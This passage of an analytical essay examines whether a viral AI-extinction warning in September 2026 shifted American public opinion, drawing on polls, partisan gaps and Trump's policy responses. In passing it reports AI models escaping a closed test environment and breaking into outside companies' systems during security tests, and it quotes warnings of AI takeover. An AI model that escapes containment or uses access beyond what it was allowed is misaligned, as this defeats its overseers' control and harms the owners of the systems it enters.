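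Coxon therefore got around a hundred times as many views as Sharma, though the ratio is rough because the counts cover different lengths of time. Lichtenberg writes that "over 100 million accounts" show the public is now open to the idea of an AI apocalypse, but one account can view a post several times, and the total also includes views from people who opened the post to laugh at it.

He attributes the difference mainly to the backlash against data centers. Several pollsters found that opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new building. In his view, Coxon reached people who were already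 angry with AI companies and so readier to believe the worst of them.

One of Lichtenberg's examples counts against this. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Most Americans already opposed data centers by then, yet Lichtenberg says no earlier episode brought a political response like September's. The comparison isn't decisive, because a letter is a less dramatic story than a resignation.

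Annenberg's panel survey gives another reason for doubt, since its respondents grew more opposed to data centers but no more negative about AI in general. People can oppose a data center because of their electricity bills without becoming more likely to believe that AI will kill them.

Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep coming across it, so they repeat it, and others then come across it more often. A trivial event, such as a popular account sharing a post early, can start the process. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. But this explanation would fit almost any viral post, and it attributes the difference between Coxon and Sharma mostly to luck, which may be correct but is hard to check.

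Hubinger's support is a simpler explanation. Axios said it made the warning "vastly more explosive". Readers can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled, but Hubinger still led one of Anthropic's safety teams. Hourly view counts could help test this explanation. If views of Coxon's post were levelling off before Hubinger wrote and then climbed steeply, his support probably mattered a lot.

### Marketing, and nothing to do

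Many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or an advertisement. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios, and a warning that its product might end the world also implied that the product was powerful. Critics had similarly suspected that the extinction statement of 2023 was advertising.

It fits this case less well, because Coxon had left the company and was telling the public that the company was reckless. Hubinger said that Anthropic did not know how to control what it was trying to build, which a company would not normally tell investors. The company might still have gained from the attention, but that would not show that either man wrote for that purpose.

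Most Americans didn't choose the marketing explanation either. In a poll for *Politico* that month, 26% said AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Landymore's conclusion that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying" goes too far, because people who reject the marketing explanation may think the leaders are sincere but wrong, or have no opinion. In another September survey, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, though people who distrust the executives can still fear what they are building.

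Another objection is that posts like Coxon's frighten readers without giving them anything to do, since a delivery driver, for example, can't make superintelligence safe. The experiment described earlier is some evidence for this, because its hopeful article increased support for regulation more than its frightening one did. A warning will probably achieve more if it comes with a remedy.

There is little sign that the public despaired, though. Landymore used the word "fatalistic" for the 17% of respondents who were "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, but people can expect a disaster and still try to prevent it. In the same poll, 48% of Americans agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify a pause. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed.

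### What the new polls asked

Five American polls about the dangers of AI came out within a month of the resignation:

- **Politico, published 16 September.** Public First asked 2,064 adults online how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. About two thirds called it at least "moderate", and 22% saw a very small risk or none.
- **CBS News, 18 September.** According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.
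- **The Economist and YouGov, 18–21 September.** The risks of AI were "very serious" to 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, as reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).
- **Quinnipiac, published 30 September.** Of adults nationally, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.
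- **Reuters and Ipsos, 30 September–5 October.** Yam News, a Taiwanese site, reported that 62% of registered voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future.

In Britain on 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This is a low bar, since someone who sees a 2% chance could reasonably call it realistic. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reported growing worry, but AI's "impact" includes jobs and much else besides extinction.

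The apparent surge in American concern may partly reflect differences between polls. In spring, 45% of Americans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race, and by the end of September Quinnipiac had found 73%. Quinnipiac used the looser wording "could potentially" and recruited its respondents differently. An AIPI poll three years earlier had also found 76% concerned, although its answer scale favoured concern.

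The Reuters/Ipsos finding that 62% of voters were worried in October 2026 has an even closer precedent. In May 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of adults thought AI's uncontrollable effects could put humanity's future at risk. The wording and the population differ, so the match may be partly luck, but it is a good reason not to present the 62% as evidence of new alarm.

The *Politico* result is also milder than Landymore's headline. The Express Tribune reported that 26% chose "moderate", and few of them would call themselves terrified of the risk. That leaves only about two fifths of the sample who chose a higher answer.

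Support for stopping AI development depended on the alternatives offered. *Politico* asked respondents to choose between a pause and continued building, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do. 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause seem to prefer a milder option when one is offered. This fits CBS's finding, and together the polls are strong evidence that most Americans wanted more caution in September.

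In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Coxon and Hubinger were mainly warning about autonomous agents.

### Whether opinion moved

Only repeated questions can show a change in opinion, and few of the September questions had recent earlier readings.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change |
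|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 |
| Opposed to the US government using AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 | +8 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, 2026 | +19 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, 2026 | −1 |

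Quinnipiac's question is the only one that had also been asked earlier in the year, and the answers barely changed. The AP-NORC poll that Bull reported in October similarly found that about as many people thought AI was moving too fast as in June. But neither question mentions extinction, and someone could start worrying about it after reading Coxon's post and still expect AI to be useful in her daily life.

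YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry has risen 19 points since 2023. That rise is too large to be chance. A typical YouGov sample of 1,100 might include 275 liberals, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points for the change between two polls. But the rise could have happened at any time in those three years, including before Coxon resigned.

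We can infer little about September from that rise. As a rough estimate, 19 points among liberals adds about 5 points nationally if liberals are a quarter of adults and nobody else changed their minds. That would take the national figure from the 43% to 46% that YouGov found in 2023 to around 50%. YouGov's last national reading before the resignation, taken between 31 March and 2 April, was 45%. A rise from 45% to 50% would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the margin of error for a change between two polls of about 1,100 people is roughly 4 points by the simple formula and nearly 6 using the margins YouGov reports.

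Even a clear rise since spring would have at least one other plausible cause, a series of security incidents involving AI models. In July, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by referring to warnings about rogue AI agents, and did not mention Coxon.

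The two causes are very hard to separate because Anthropic's last disclosure in that series came the day after Coxon's post, and some readers would have seen both stories in the same week. The stories may also have reinforced each other, since a prediction that AI will escape human control sounds less far-fetched after news of AI systems breaking into companies.

Most participants in the focus groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) hadn't heard the story of the escaped OpenAI model, and it made catastrophe seem more plausible to them. The evidence is slight, but if these participants were typical, many people in August didn't know about the break-ins and would have found them persuasive. Coxon's post could then have mattered mainly by drawing attention to a subject that already had good evidence behind it.

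A pollster could have learned much more by asking YouGov's extinction question every week from July, along with whether respondents had heard of the break-ins, the resignation, both or neither. This would still leave selection bias, because people who follow AI news were probably more worried to begin with. Surveying the same people before and after the resignation would remove most of that bias.

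Extinction headlines had a small effect in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which is a rough guide to what to expect. A post seen while scrolling may have less effect, and weeks of coverage may have more. The events of September 2026 are strong evidence that a warning about extinction can capture enormous attention, but much weaker evidence that this one changed many minds.

### Democrats and Republicans

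The clearest change since 2023 is that liberals have become more concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity. That year the two groups were about equally concerned, and AIPI found almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. By 2026 YouGov found a gap of 17 points, because liberals' concern had risen while conservatives' was the same as in 2023.

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. Democrats and Republicans differed by 24 points on whether AI's risks are "very serious". In the *Politico* poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and equal shares of both groups were "almost certain". Among Harris voters, 58% wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

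This split seems to predate Coxon's post. In February and March, months before he resigned, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, though the question didn't name AI.

President Trump's support for the industry is one likely reason. Democrats may have come to see AI as part of an agenda they oppose, while Republicans may have been reluctant to criticise something the president favoured. The messengers could matter too. In Engagious's July focus groups, AI executives' warnings had worked better on the liberals than on the conservatives. If that is true more widely, three years of such warnings would have changed mostly liberals' opinions.

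Republicans have not become enthusiastic about AI, however. They are more likely than other Americans to trust businesses to use it responsibly, but Gallup (2026) found that the share who do fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any political group. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats put safety ahead of innovation. Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 42% weren't sure, although 77% approved of his work as president.

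Similarly, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll supported stricter government regulation of AI. Disagreement about how frightening AI is has not yet led the two groups to opposite views on whether to regulate it.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

Trump at first dismissed the alarm. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). That month he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*.

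By the end of September the administration had reached a voluntary agreement with several leading AI companies, which promised to follow safety principles that included independent audits. The agreement set no penalty for breaking it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed the following week, 57% said the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. A third of Republicans shared that view of the administration. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes Reuters as saying that most voters wanted new regulations.

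In early November, Reuters reported that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. In early December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, still under the voluntary agreement.

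Public opinion may have pushed Trump towards accepting some safeguards, especially with congressional elections on 3 November. The order of events is consistent with this, but the break-ins themselves or company leaders' requests for coordination could also have persuaded him. Congress had passed no law regulating AI by early October, and Yam News reported that none was expected until after the elections.

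Researchers continued to issue warnings. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI on human feedback and once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the company's board the week Coxon resigned. He wrote then that if people built superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die".

In November he went further at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Forbes Australia quoted him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Unlike his September warning, which depended on someone building superintelligence without better safeguards, this one gave a timeframe and stated no condition. His remark can't be compared with Hubinger's 10%, because he gave no number for "high" and a takeover need not kill everyone. It does show that someone on the board of a leading AI company was alarmed.

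### Whether AI became a voting issue

Before September, few voters treated AI as a priority. In early summer, Jain found that 6% put it among their top two issues. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,215 adults from 21 to 24 August, less than three weeks before the resignation, can't provide a later baseline because its list of the country's most important problems didn't include AI. In that poll, 22% chose the economy and jobs and 7% chose "other", the option most people who wanted to name AI would have had to choose (Ipsos, 2026).

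In an October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters called AI a threat to American workers, more than said so of foreign competition (74%), large companies (73%) or illegal immigration (60%). Respondents could call all four a threat, and those who fear AI may still vote based on immigration or grocery prices. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, said that AI was an important consideration but was not, and should not be, the issue most Americans cared about most.

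Neither party was well placed to gain votes from AI, either. Between 9 and 13 October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked a half-sample of about 1,270 adults which party they trusted to do a better job on various issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 6% both equally, while 49% trusted neither (Ipsos, 2026). That was the largest share trusting neither party on any of the poll's thirteen issues, ahead of 41% on reducing corruption. Voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to choose between them on that issue, even if they are very worried about it.

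The November Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved. Dissatisfaction had therefore lasted about two months beyond the week of the viral post. But a voter could disapprove because of jobs, data centers or the president in general, so the result doesn't show that fear of extinction lasted too. Repeating YouGov's extinction question and Jain's question about top issues, in the same words, after news coverage has declined would be a better test.
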